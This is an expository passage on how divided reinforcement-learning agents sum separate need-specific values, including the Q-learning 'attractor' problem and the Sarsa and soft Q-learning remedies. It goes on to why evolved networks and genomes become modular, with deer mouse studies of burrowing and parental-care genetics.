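The formula for the reward probably explains part of this failure. The broken need was 15 units from its set point, and 15⁴ is 50,625. If the agent was also one unit short of food, the reward for refilling that need would have been 1 before the change. Afterwards, if the broken need still counted towards the total, the reward for the same meal would have been √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002. The single agent would then have received almost no reward for meeting the needs it still could, while each subagent went on receiving its full reward. A fairer comparison would use a single agent that learns from a plain sum of the four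 subagents' rewards, so that no need could shrink the reward for another. Metoyer's puzzle-solving learners had a reward of that kind. Any advantage the subagents kept over such an agent would be due to their separate value functions.

The same group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports three advantages for divided agents across a variety of environments. They explored without external prompting, coped better when the environment changed, and kept their needs in balance as the number of needs grew. Based on a supporting analysis, the paper attributes the last two advantages to the exploration and to a more efficient representation of the world.

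The number of needs could matter so much because each added need multiplies the possible combinations. If each need is either low or satisfied, four needs can combine in 16 ways and ten needs in 1,024. A single agent may have to learn what a food patch is worth in each combination. A subagent that handles only the need for food, and learns as if it decided every move, has just two conditions to learn about. The experimenters divided the agent by hand, so the results don't explain how a brain would come to be divided, which is a question about how networks evolve.

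### When separate values add up

Each subagent's task is so small because we assume that the subagent decides every move. That assumption is also false, because the animal acts on the sum across subagents.

Adding up separate values is safe as long as the animal's way of behaving is fixed. Suppose a rat always follows the same routine, and write *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on for the food it brings at each step and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on for the water. The expected total of a sum is the sum of the expected totals, so

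*V*(food and water) = *V*(food) + *V*(water).

This holds for any number of needs and any discount. It also holds if some needs count more than others, since each value can be multiplied by its weight before the values are added. The rat in the maze used this fact when it became thirsty and recalculated that the right arm was better.

Problems arise when each subagent assumes a different routine. Suppose an animal stands at a junction. Going left brings 10 units of food, going right brings 10 units of water, and going straight ahead brings 7 of each. The animal can take only one path, but it can wait a step before choosing. Food and water matter equally, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best choice is to go straight ahead at once, for a total of 14.

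Suppose each subagent learns by Q-learning, which assumes that the learner will take the best available action next. For the food subagent, the best action after waiting is to go left, so it values waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9. The water subagent also values waiting at 9, because its best next action is to go right.

| Action | Food subagent's value | Water subagent's value | Sum | What the animal can really get |
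|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead | 7 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 | 12.6 at most |

Waiting has the highest sum, so the animal waits. At the next step it is still at the same junction with the same values, so it waits again, and this repeats forever. Each subagent's estimate would be correct if that subagent controlled the animal, but the animal cannot go both left and right. The best total for food and water together is never more than the best for food plus the best for water, and it is usually less. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives two names researchers use for this error, "illusion of control" and "attractor phenomenon".

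Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already analysed this kind of design, in which subagents report Q-values and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. They found it better than letting each subagent simply recommend an action. One reason is that, at the junction, the food subagent would recommend left and the water subagent right, and neither would recommend the compromise that serves both. But they also showed that the sum leads to worse behaviour overall when the subagents use Q-learning.

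Dulberg and colleagues' subagents used Q-learning, yet their agent did well. Their discount factor may be one reason. At the junction, waiting appears to be worth 20γ, which is more than 14 only if γ is above 0.7. They used 0.5, which they had found worked best for the single agent, and with that value an agent would go straight ahead. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well summed Q-values would work for an animal that has to plan further ahead. Still, *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that splitting up the reward has worked well in practice, although the summed values are not optimal.

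### Learning from what the whole animal does

Russell and Zimdars's own remedy was a different learning rule, called Sarsa. Under Sarsa, a subagent values an action by its reward plus γ times its own Q-value for whatever the whole animal does next. At the junction, an animal that keeps waiting learns that waiting leads to more waiting. If α is 0.1, each wait lowers both subagents' values for waiting by 1%, and after about 25 waits the sum falls below 14 and the animal goes ahead. From then on, each subagent expects waiting to be followed by going ahead, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 to each of them and 12.6 in total, and the animal has no more reason to wait. Russell and Zimdars proved that subagents that learn this way reach the behaviour that is best for the sum of their rewards.

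In one variant, each subagent learns from the next action that would be best for the group, even if the animal did something else. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) used this variant to train a robot with one network for each part of its reward. The result should match that of training on the whole reward, but people can also look at the separate values to see why the robot preferred one action to another.

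This remedy weakens the best argument for separate value functions, which is that an animal can use old knowledge as soon as its needs change. Suppose a corridor ends in a fork, with food on the left and water on the right. A rat who has been hungry for weeks always turns left. Under Sarsa, her water subagent's value for the corridor falls to zero because she never reaches water through it. When she becomes thirsty, she ignores the corridor even though it leads to water. Under Q-learning, the water subagent would still value the corridor correctly, since it assumes that it will get to choose at the fork. The problem didn't arise in the earlier maze because the rat made only one choice there.

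Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, tested both faults in simulations. In the first simulation, an agent chose between two paths with two steps each. One path led to the most of one juice and the other to the most of a second juice. Counting both juices, the left path was worth 3.5 and the right path 4.5, but the summed Q-learning values were 5 for each, so the agent chose at random. In the second simulation, the priority alternated between the juices. Agents that learned by Sarsa partly unlearned the value of one juice while they pursued the other, and their estimates never settled. Mahajan and Seymour point out that experimenters could look for this in animals, since an animal that learns like Sarsa should be slow to switch when the rules change, and its estimate for the neglected juice should have decayed.

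They propose a third learning rule, soft Q-learning. The agent has a default way of behaving, for example choosing at random, and pays a penalty for departing from it. The value of a state then depends on all the available actions instead of only the best one:

*V*(*s*) = τ × log(the average of exp(*Q*/τ) over the actions that the default would take),

where τ sets the size of the penalty. When τ is small, this is close to the Q-value of the best action. When τ is large, it is close to a plain average. Subagents that learn in this way keep stable values while priorities shift, and Mahajan and Seymour show that one can combine the values without any error if one combines the rewards by the same kind of formula.

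That condition matters because the formula takes a soft maximum of the rewards instead of adding them. At the junction, with τ = 1 and equal weights, going left would count as log(½e¹⁰ + ½e⁰) ≈ 9.3 and going ahead as only 7. An agent with this goal would take all the food and no water. That may be right for an animal choosing between two interchangeable juices, but it is wrong for one that needs both food and water to survive. Mahajan and Seymour also tried ordinary sums of rewards with their learning rule and found that this worked better than summing Q-learning values, but the exact guarantee applies to the soft maximum.

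Separation therefore helps a learner learn faster and reuse what it knows when its needs change, but none of these rules also gives it an exact answer for every mixture of needs. A single agent that could see its own needs and had unlimited time would learn the best behaviour without subagents, so separation, like the reward for novelty in the corridors, helps only learners with limits.

Brains may contain separate values of this kind. Mahajan and Seymour cite evidence that dopamine neurons that connect to different targets respond to different rewards, such as food and water. This would fit a divided learner, but it would not show how the brain combines the values.

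### One body, one choice

A divided agent still needs a common currency. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes Dulberg and colleagues' subagents as competing at the moment of choice, but they compete by adding up their Q-values, which works only if the values of food and water are on the same scale. Dulberg and colleagues doubt that the brain uses a common currency, yet their own agent relied on one. They could reasonably weight its four needs equally because all four had the same set point and drained at the same speed. A rat's needs are less alike. It can live much longer without food than without water, so something has to set the value of food relative to water.

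The biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston argued in the 1980s that expected reproductive success can provide a common scale for weighing different needs. Suppose a rat can stay in her nest tonight or go out to feed, and that a fox kills one in 20 of the rats that go out. If she is starving, she has a 50% chance of living till morning without a meal and a 90% chance with one. Going out gives her 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, so she should go. If she is well fed, her chances are 98% without a meal and 99% with one. Going out gives her 94%, so she should stay. Hunger and foxes can be weighed against each other because both affect her chance of living to breed. The rat can't do this calculation, but she can inherit a hunger and a fear whose strengths roughly agree with it.

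The philosopher David Spurrett asks why a brain would need such a scale. In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), he defines a preference as an internal state that ranks the available actions by expected value, and argues that preferences evolved because they help an animal use its body efficiently. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, he imagines a creature built like a Swiss Army knife, with one part for drinking, another for putting food in its mouth and another for scratching its head. It would be enormous, and most of its parts would be idle most of the time. Real animals use the same limbs for many purposes, which is much more efficient, but a dog can't walk and scratch with the same leg at once, so its nervous system has to select one use.

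The main objection to Spurrett's argument is that the behaviour that wins a conflict need not be the more valuable one. A fixed order of priority would also settle every conflict, without measuring value. One of his examples is a sea slug that eats nearly any animal matter it meets, including the eggs of other slugs. While it lays its own eggs, it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so it doesn't weigh the eggs against its hunger.

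Spurrett replies that a fixed order wastes opportunities. If water always came before food, a rat would pass up a large meal for a single drop of water. An animal could instead switch between modes, such as feeding and fleeing, but it would still have to decide when to switch and, while feeding, which food to choose. It also couldn't compare everything in a physical unit such as calories, because it is sometimes short of energy, sometimes of water and sometimes of time, so the scale has to be more abstract than any of the things it compares.

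The best evidence for such a scale comes from laboratory animals making trade-offs. Shizgal and Conover found that rats would trade sugar solution against electrical stimulation of the brain's reward circuits, and that they responded sensibly when one option combined the two. They concluded that the brain must represent the value of all competing rewards on one dimension. Spurrett claims only that this would be a good way to do it. Other researchers recorded neurons that control eye movements in monkeys that chose between targets by looking at them. Before each movement, the activity of these neurons reflected how much juice the monkey could expect from each target, and in a later experiment neurons of this kind also reflected the value of social rewards. Thus, however the brain handles food and drink earlier, a common scale may appear close to the muscles, at the last stage where incompatible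 movements compete, which would suit a divided learner.

Still, Spurrett concedes that no animal ranks all its options completely and consistently. The nervous system tends to register amounts relative to what it has recently been used to, so the value of the same meal changes with the other options present. Comparing every option with every other would also take too long, so an animal may decide first between foraging and resting, and only then between two patches of food. Some acts, like a newborn's first efforts to feed, are so urgent that they probably involve no comparison. Spurrett expects real brains to use a mixture of methods, perhaps with fine distinctions among foods and much cruder rules for everything else.

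Such a patchwork is hard to tell from a full common currency by watching an animal. Very hungry animals forage in dangerous places that well-fed ones avoid. They could be weighing food against danger on one scale, or they could be following a simple rule to flee above a certain level of risk, with hunger raising that level.

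## Why evolved networks split into parts: simulations with costly connections

Dulberg and colleagues divided their agent by hand, giving each need its own network. If a rat's brain has separate circuits for hunger and fear, evolution must have separated them, and biologists disagree about why.

Much of the discussion starts from *pleiotropy*, the effect of one gene or mutation on several traits. *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (Zhang, 2023) gives the example of the mutations that cause cystic fibrosis, a lung disease, and also make men infertile. Pleiotropy is a problem when only one trait needs to change. Suppose winters get longer and rats would do better with bigger appetites. If the only mutations that increase appetite also make rats careless about foxes, selection can't increase appetite without increasing carelessness too. Selection could increase appetite alone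 if different genes controlled the two traits.

Wagner and Altenberg (1996) turned this into a general argument in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*. *Evolvability* is a population's capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can use, and they point out that mutation and selection don't guarantee it. In 1959 Friedberg tried to evolve computer programs by changing the code at random and keeping the best versions. Nearly every change scrambled what a program did, so selection had nothing to improve. In 1992 Koza, who also used selection, succeeded by exchanging whole branches of programs, so that a random change could alter one piece and leave the rest working.

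Wagner and Altenberg conclude that step-by-step improvement is possible only if progress in one part doesn't usually undo earlier progress in another. Pleiotropy therefore has to be limited, and they think organisms limit it by *modularity*, or organisation into parts with dense connections inside them and few between them. Here the connections run from genes to traits, so one group of genes mostly affects one set of related traits. Their example is the fruit fly's eye. When Halder and colleagues switched on a single gene, *eyeless*, in the wrong tissues, whole eyes with lenses and receptors that responded to light grew on the flies' wings, legs and antennae.

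### How often a random change helps

In 1930, the population geneticist R. A. Fisher described the problem geometrically. He treated each of an animal's *n* traits as one dimension of a space. The animal is a point in that space, at a distance *z* from the point where every trait is at its best. A mutation moves the animal a distance *r* in a random direction, and is helpful if it brings the animal closer to the best point.

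If θ is the angle between the mutation's direction and the direction of the best point, then

(new distance)² = *z*² − 2*zr* cos θ + *r*².

This is smaller than *z*² when cos θ is greater than *r*/2*z*. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to any direction one cares about, so cos θ is usually close to zero. More exactly, √*n* × cos θ follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The approximation is already very good with ten traits, according to simulations in *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021). The probability that a mutation helps is therefore about

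1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*z*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of the bell curve that lies below *x*. The table shows the results for two sizes of mutation.

| Size of mutation | 25 traits | 100 traits | 400 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.05*z* | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| *r* = 0.2*z* | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Very small mutations help almost half the time however many traits an animal has, but in 2000 H. A. Orr showed that complex animals evolving in tiny steps would adapt slowly. A new mutation that brings only a small advantage usually disappears by chance before it can spread, because the few animals that carry it happen to die young. In an animal with more traits, fewer mutations help, and those that do bring smaller gains, so chance eliminates more of them. By Orr's formula, an animal with twice as many traits would adapt at a quarter of the speed even if all its mutations were of the most useful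 size. Orr called this the *cost of complexity*.

Fisher and Orr assumed that every mutation changes every trait. Suppose instead that 400 traits fall into 16 groups of 25, that each mutation changes only one group, and that only the traits to do with fear are out of date. A mutation of size 0.2*z* in the fear group has a 0.31 probability of helping. The 15 out of 16 mutations that fall in other groups do harm, so the overall share of helpful mutations is still only about 2%. But each helpful mutation now moves the animal about seven times as far towards the best point and is less likely to disappear by chance. Orr's formula implies that the population would adapt about 36 times as fast. In this model, separate control helps only because the traits get out of date unevenly. If all 16 groups were equally out of date, the same calculation would give it no advantage.

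### How many traits real mutations change

Real mutations seem to change far fewer traits than Fisher assumed. Zhang reviews studies in which researchers disabled one gene at a time. The median gene affected 6 of 308 traits in mice and 7 of 279 cell-shape traits in yeast, while a few genes affected a great many. Among human genes with any known effect, the median gene affected 5 of 558 traits.

These figures are probably too low. Zhang calculates that in a population of a million, selection can act on a 0.001% change in a moderately important trait, which almost no laboratory could detect. The figures also depend on which traits are counted. Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, counted broad categories of symptoms and found a median of 4 for mouse genes and 11 for human genes involved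 in inherited disease. The links between genes and traits still fell into groups more than expected by chance in all four of their datasets.

Behaviour may be an exception. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports screens in which researchers disrupted fruit fly genes by inserting pieces of DNA. Of the insertions tested, 37% changed how flies moved after a startle and 35% changed how aggressive they were. If a third of all disruptions affect aggression, few of the genes involved can affect aggression alone.

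Pleiotropy also slows adaptation less than Orr calculated. Orr assumed that the total size of a mutation's effects was the same however many traits it touched. But in yeast, mice and the plant *Arabidopsis*, mutations that touch more traits also tend to change each of them more. Zhang reports that with this correction, a population adapts fastest when its mutations affect an intermediate number of traits. *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast* notes that large early gains in microbial evolution experiments often come from single mutations that improve several traits at once. The yeast in that experiment acquired more modular changes only later.

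### Networks that pay for their wiring

Clearly defined modules are easier to study in a computer than in an animal. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small neural networks to read a retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to answer whether both sides contained an object. Each network was tested on all 256 possible patterns and scored by the share it got right. A network could solve the task by processing each side separately and combining the answers at the end, but the scoring didn't require this.

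Signals passed from the eight inputs through three layers, with at most eight, four and two nodes, to a single output. Each connection had a strength of −2, −1, 1 or 2. Each run evolved a population of 1,000 networks, initially random, for 25,000 generations. Offspring were copies in which connections could appear, disappear or change strength.

Clune and colleagues ran 50 simulations in which selection acted on performance alone and 50 in which it also favoured less wiring. They measured wiring as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the nodes placed to make that sum as small as possible. Wiring counted in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks, so performance mattered more.

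They measured modularity with a standard score, Q, which is the share of connections that lie within groups of nodes minus the share expected in a random network with the same number of connections. A program chooses the groups that give the highest score. A network of two equal halves with no connections between them scores 0.5, and if one connection in ten crosses between the halves, the score is 0.4.

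| | Performance alone | Performance and cheap wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Median performance | 98% | 100% |
| Median modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one node that solves the left side and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

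The last two rows measure evolvability. Clune and colleagues took 50 networks of each kind, all of which already performed perfectly so that neither kind had a head start, and changed the question to whether there was an object on the left *or* on the right. A network with a separate detector for each side has to change only the last step. The networks with less wiring adapted in about a twentieth as many generations as the others, both for this change and for the reverse.

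Networks that evolved under a connection cost performed better because fewer connections had to evolve correctly and a mutation in a modular network damages only one part. Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at almost every combination, including many with high connection cost and low modularity, so selection for performance alone did not favor modular networks over these. Among perfect networks below a certain connection cost, those with lower costs were more modular.

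Several checks make it unlikely that a quirk of the set-up produced the modules. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results, as did shuffling the positions of the inputs. Modules did not evolve when a random number replaced the wiring cost, or when mutations were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one, so the result depended on selection against wiring. When the task needed all eight pixels at once and had no natural parts, selection against wiring still raised modularity, but by less.

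Modules may not be the whole reason these networks adapt quickly. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) evolved networks to solve a logic problem built up in stages. In one experiment, they selected for less wiring and against modularity. These networks were no more modular than those selected for performance alone, yet they adapted faster to a new problem. Mengistu and colleagues attribute this to the networks' hierarchy, in which small solutions feed into larger ones. Having fewer connections to adjust may have helped too.

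### Goals that change one piece at a time

Before this work, the leading explanation was that modules evolve because environments change. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, who also used the retina task, changed the goal repeatedly during evolution. The goals combined the same subproblems in different ways, such as "left and right" and "left or right". Networks that evolved under these changing goals became modular and adapted quickly, unlike those that evolved under a fixed goal. Each switch favoured networks that kept the two detectors and altered only how they were combined. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later found the same effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

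The idea that changing environments make networks modular has some support from nature, since bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks. But the environment must change in the right way and often enough. In Clune and colleagues' simulations, networks selected for less wiring under a fixed goal were about as modular as networks whose goals changed at the rate that best promoted modularity, and more modular than those whose goals changed slowly. Networks that had both selection for less wiring and changing goals were the most modular. In the simulated hosts and parasites of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target kept alternating, but modularity did not increase at any setting, even when only half of the target changed.

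### Preparation for the future or cheap wiring

If modules are useful because they make later evolution faster, it is hard to see how selection produced them. A mutation spreads because of its effects on its current carriers, regardless of whether the goal later changes from "and" to "or". Draghi and Wagner (2008) reply that selection often appears to anticipate the future because it accumulates information about the past. If past environments predict future ones, a lineage that has often had to adjust its appetite will tend to have an appetite that is easy to adjust. Draghi and Wagner see no logical paradox, and how well past environments predict future ones is an empirical question.

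Some biologists also object that evolvability could spread only through competition between whole populations, because only populations evolve. In 1981 Günter Wagner showed that such competition isn't necessary. A gene that makes helpful mutations more common elsewhere in the genome can spread along with the mutations it helped to produce. Wagner and Altenberg accept this but note that sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, which soon separates such a gene from those mutations. The mechanism works well only without that shuffling, so it would not work well in rats, which reproduce sexually.

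Wagner and Altenberg suggest that modularity could evolve through a more immediate benefit. When selection is changing one trait and holding the others steady, a gene that blocks side effects on the others helps its carriers at once. But in their simulation of 200 individuals, the trait under selection moved by 14 standard deviations over about 4,000 generations, while the genetic control of its variability changed only gradually. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) simulated gene networks that became more modular when they had to produce two partly overlapping patterns of activity, but still found no consensus on how modularity evolves.

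Clune and colleagues propose that modules begin as a by-product of selection for shorter wiring. Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones cause delays, so an animal with shorter wiring benefits immediately, even if its environment never changes and however sex shuffles its genes. Studies of several nervous systems suggest that evolution has placed neurons in ways that keep total wiring short. Once this has produced some modules, selection for evolvability could increase them further, so the two explanations are compatible.

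The by-product account is the more convincing explanation of how modules start, because it needs neither foresight nor a particular kind of environment. The simulations do not show how much of the modularity in real brains it explains. As Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how strongly selection acts against wiring in living animals. Even simulations with a fixed goal did not fully separate the explanations, because modular networks also improved faster towards the original goal. Modularity could also be a by-product of how mutations work. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* that mutations that add a random amount to a connection's strength seldom lead to modules. Mutations that multiply the strength tend to keep near-zero connections close to zero, so they produce modules more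 readily when the task has separable parts. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, sparse wiring strengthened the modularity that other mechanisms produced.

### From recognising patterns to having drives

These networks have no drives, don't learn during their lives, and receive no rewards. Their modules detect patterns, and applying the result to steering signals requires at least two more assumptions.

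The circuits behind drives plausibly face a task with separable parts. Hunger depends on the stomach and the blood, while fear of foxes depends on smells, sounds and shadows. A brain that had to compute both signals with as little wiring as possible would probably compute them in different places and combine them only near the motor output, much as the retina networks combined left and right in the last step. However, the experimenters had already given those networks two sides to recognise. Pressure to save wiring favours keeping two necessary circuits apart, but it doesn't explain why a brain has two drives, since a brain with a single drive for good bodily condition would presumably need even less wiring.

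The other assumption is that separate parts of a network are under separate genetic control. In Clune and colleagues' simulation, this was automatically true because each mutation altered a single connection or node. Animals don't have one gene for each connection. Zhang gives the example of a human gene that is active in both the eye and the heart, where its product seems to do unrelated jobs. Mutations that cut the product short are linked to both cataracts and heart disease, although the two organs are clearly separate. A hunger circuit and a fear circuit could likewise lie far apart in the brain and still share most of their genes, and then selection could not easily adjust one without the other. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey could evolve more fear without more appetite because the simulation gave each reward weight its own mutations.

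The genetic connections between traits can change. *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* compared the effects of disabling the same 100 regulatory genes in two strains of one yeast species. About 85% of the side effects on other genes' activity differed between the strains. Evolution could therefore have separated the genetic control of hunger and fear even if the two once shared it. Biologists can test whether it did so for particular behaviours by crossing animals that behave differently and checking whether their descendants inherit the behaviours separately.

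## Changing one behaviour at a time: the genetics of deer mice

The deer mice of North America, the genus *Peromyscus*, suit such crosses unusually well. The genus has more than 50 species in almost every kind of habitat, according to Harvard University's *Deer Mouse (Peromyscus maniculatus)* (2025). Two of these species are closely related but behave very differently. *Peromyscus maniculatus*, the deer mouse proper, lives in prairies and forests across much of the continent, digs short burrows and mates promiscuously. *Peromyscus polionotus*, the oldfield mouse, lives in open fields in the southeastern United States, digs long burrows and is monogamous. The two species interbreed in the laboratory and produce fertile hybrids.

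### How a cross separates behaviours

Differences in behaviour are not always genetic. Island and mainland deer mice differ in aggression in the wild, but the review *Behavioral genetics and genomics* reports that the difference disappeared when the offspring of wild mice grew up in the same laboratory. Burrowing and parental care still differ between the two species in the laboratory, and they hardly change when parents of one species raise pups of the other, which suggests that these differences are genetic.

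A first-generation hybrid has one set of chromosomes from each species. When it makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes swap segments, so each egg or sperm carries a different mix of the two species' DNA. If the hybrid mates with a deer mouse, then at any place in the genome about half of the offspring will have two deer mouse copies and half will have one copy from each species. Researchers measure the behaviour of a few hundred such offspring and read their DNA at many marked places. If the mice with an oldfield copy at one marker dig longer tunnels than the rest, a gene that lengthens tunnels probably lies nearby.

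Geneticists measure the evidence that a marker is linked to a behaviour with a *lod score*, the base-10 logarithm of how many times more likely the data are if the link exists than if it doesn't. With so many markers, some will score well by chance. Researchers therefore shuffle the behaviour scores among the mice, often a thousand times, and record the genome's highest lod score each time. A lod score from the unshuffled data counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of these highest scores.

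Hybrids would inherit two behaviours together if one region controlled both, but if different regions control them, some hybrids will combine the behaviour of one species with that of the other, such as a short burrow with an escape tunnel.

### Burrows with and without a back door

In *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013) studied burrows because they are a record of behaviour that one can measure with a ruler. An oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel to a nest chamber, then a second tunnel that stops just below the surface. If a snake comes in through the entrance, the mouse can break out through the second tunnel. At eight sites in the wild, these burrows averaged 181 cm in total length. Soil affected their depth but not their length. Deer mice dig a short tunnel to a nest, with no escape tunnel.

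In the laboratory, Weber and colleagues put each mouse in a box with 700 kg of packed sand for about two days, then filled the burrow with foam and measured the cast. They tested every mouse three times. Mice that had never touched sand before dug the burrow typical of their species. All 13 first-generation hybrids dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were as long as those of oldfield mice.

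Weber and colleagues then crossed these hybrids with deer mice and tested 272 offspring. About one in eight (36 mice) dug an entrance tunnel as long as an oldfield mouse's. That is the share one would expect if a mouse needed the oldfield copy at three places in the genome, since ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. Of the 272 mice, 46% dug an escape tunnel, close to the half one would expect if the trait depended on a single place. Entrance tunnel length and escape tunnel digging were only weakly correlated.

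Genetic mapping also linked the entrance and escape tunnels to different regions of the genome. Three regions affected the length of the entrance tunnel, each adding about 3 cm, and together they explained about 15% of the variation. A fourth region, on a different chromosome from the others, made an escape tunnel 30% more likely. At all four, the oldfield copy made the burrow longer or more elaborate, as expected if natural selection had favoured such burrows.

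The region linked to escape tunnels explained only 6% of the variation, which weakens the case from the 46% figure that a single region is responsible. Weber and colleagues suggest that the gene may lie far from their nearest marker, which would hide most of its effect, or that several regions may contribute, with a tunnel appearing only in mice that inherit enough of them.

A study of this size also misses small effects. Geneticists often convert a lod score into the share of variation explained with the formula

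share explained = 1 − 10^(−2 × lod / *n*),

where *n* is the number of mice. The threshold in the burrow study was a lod of about 3. With 272 mice, a region must explain about 5% of the variation to reach 3. A region that explained 1% would typically score about 0.6, and nobody would notice it. So if a tunnel-length region also had a small effect on escape tunnels, it would still look as though it affected length alone. The map rules out large shared effects but not small ones.

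### A longer burrow through a different kick

An oldfield mouse might dig a longer burrow than a deer mouse because it likes digging more, or because it digs better. Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, seemed to find evidence that it likes digging more. Oldfield mice dug complete burrows from 17 days of age, before they would normally be weaned, while deer mice did so only from 27 days. The oldfield mice were also smaller and ran less on a wheel, so they were not simply more athletic.

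Metz and colleagues bred 60 new hybrids and tested their DNA at the four regions from the earlier map. One of the regions linked to tunnel length affected burrowing in both young and adult mice. Of the young mice with an oldfield copy of this region, 65% dug a burrow early, compared with 39% of the others. As adults, mice with an oldfield copy dug about 28 cm, compared with 22 cm for the others. Metz and colleagues suggested that the region might increase the drive to burrow, which would make a mouse start younger and dig further throughout its life.

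In *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested this region on its own. They narrowed it down with 892 hybrids from five generations, then bred deer mice that carried oldfield DNA almost only in this region, which is less than 0.5% of the genome. Mice with one oldfield copy dug burrows averaging 13.6 cm, while their siblings without one averaged 11.0 cm.

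To see how they did it, Harringmeyer and colleagues attached a sloping, transparent tube of wet sand to each cage and filmed the mouse for an hour. They first compared the two species. Oldfield mice entered the tube sooner, started digging sooner and spent more time digging than deer mice, which suggests a stronger drive to dig. They also used more hindkicks, in which both hind legs throw loose sand backwards. Hindkicks made up about 30% of their digging movements, compared with under 3% for deer mice.

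The oldfield stretch of DNA changed only how the mice dug. Mice that carried it did not start digging significantly sooner or dig for significantly longer, but hindkicks made up 7.6% of their digging movements, compared with 4.2% for their siblings. A difference in digging style could also explain the earlier result without any change in drive. Nearly all the young mice in Metz and colleagues' study scratched at the sand, whatever their species, but a young mouse that clears the sand away well is more likely to finish a burrow.

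With about 70 mice, Harringmeyer and colleagues could have missed a small effect on drive. The region's effect on burrow length also shrank as the tests became stricter, from 4.4 cm in the original hybrids to 3.6 cm over all five generations and 2.6 cm in the specially bred line. Mapping studies often exaggerate the effects of the regions they detect, because a region is more likely to pass the threshold when chance inflates its score. The rest of the genome may also influence the size of the effect. Still, the species seem to differ in their drive to dig, and this region accounts for little or none of that difference, so evolution could change the kick without changing the genes for the drive, wherever they are.

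### Mothers, fathers and nests

Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, studied several behaviours that all serve to care for pups. Oldfield fathers build nests, lick their pups and huddle over them as much as mothers do, while deer mouse fathers do little of this. To measure these behaviours, Bendesky and colleagues gave each parent some cotton, added one of its pups half an hour later and recorded what the parent did. They scored the nest from 0, for untouched cotton, to 4, for a nest with a complete roof.

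Researchers crossed first-generation hybrids with one another and tested 769 of the offspring, 419 fathers and 350 mothers, with their own pups. Twelve regions of the genome affected at least one of six parental behaviours. Eight affected fathers and mothers differently, so a mutation could make fathers more attentive without changing mothers as much.

Some genomic regions affected one behaviour and others affected several. One affected how much fathers huddled, licked and retrieved pups, while two others affected only nest building, in both sexes. Fathers that huddled more also licked more (correlation 0.88), but nest building was less strongly correlated with the other behaviours (0.22 to 0.43).

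The region with the strongest effect was one of the two that affected nest building. Bendesky and colleagues narrowed down its 498 genes by measuring gene activity in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates parenting and bodily needs. Of these genes, 23 differed in activity between the species. For nine of the 23, the two species' copies also differed in activity within hybrids. A hybrid carries both copies in the same cells, so the cause must lie in the DNA close to the gene. One of the nine was the gene for vasopressin, a hormone that also acts as a signal between neurons. Deer mice, which build poorer nests, made 2.8 times as much of its messenger RNA as the other species.

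Bendesky and colleagues then injected vasopressin into the brains of oldfield parents. The parents built worse nests but licked, huddled over and retrieved their pups as before. Oxytocin, a similar hormone, had no measurable effect. In house mice, silencing vasopressin neurons in one part of the hypothalamus increased nest building, and activating them reduced it.

This is good evidence that vasopressin restrains nest building, and fairly good evidence that it explains part of the difference between the species. The region contains hundreds of other genes, so settling the second point would require swapping the vasopressin gene's DNA alone. Vasopressin also has many other effects, including on anxiety in rodents, so it is surprising that a change in its level affects so little else. A change limited to certain cells might explain this. *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area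 of behaviorally divergent deer mice*, a later comparison of the same two species, reports that they have different numbers of vasopressin neurons in the preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus important for mating and parenting.

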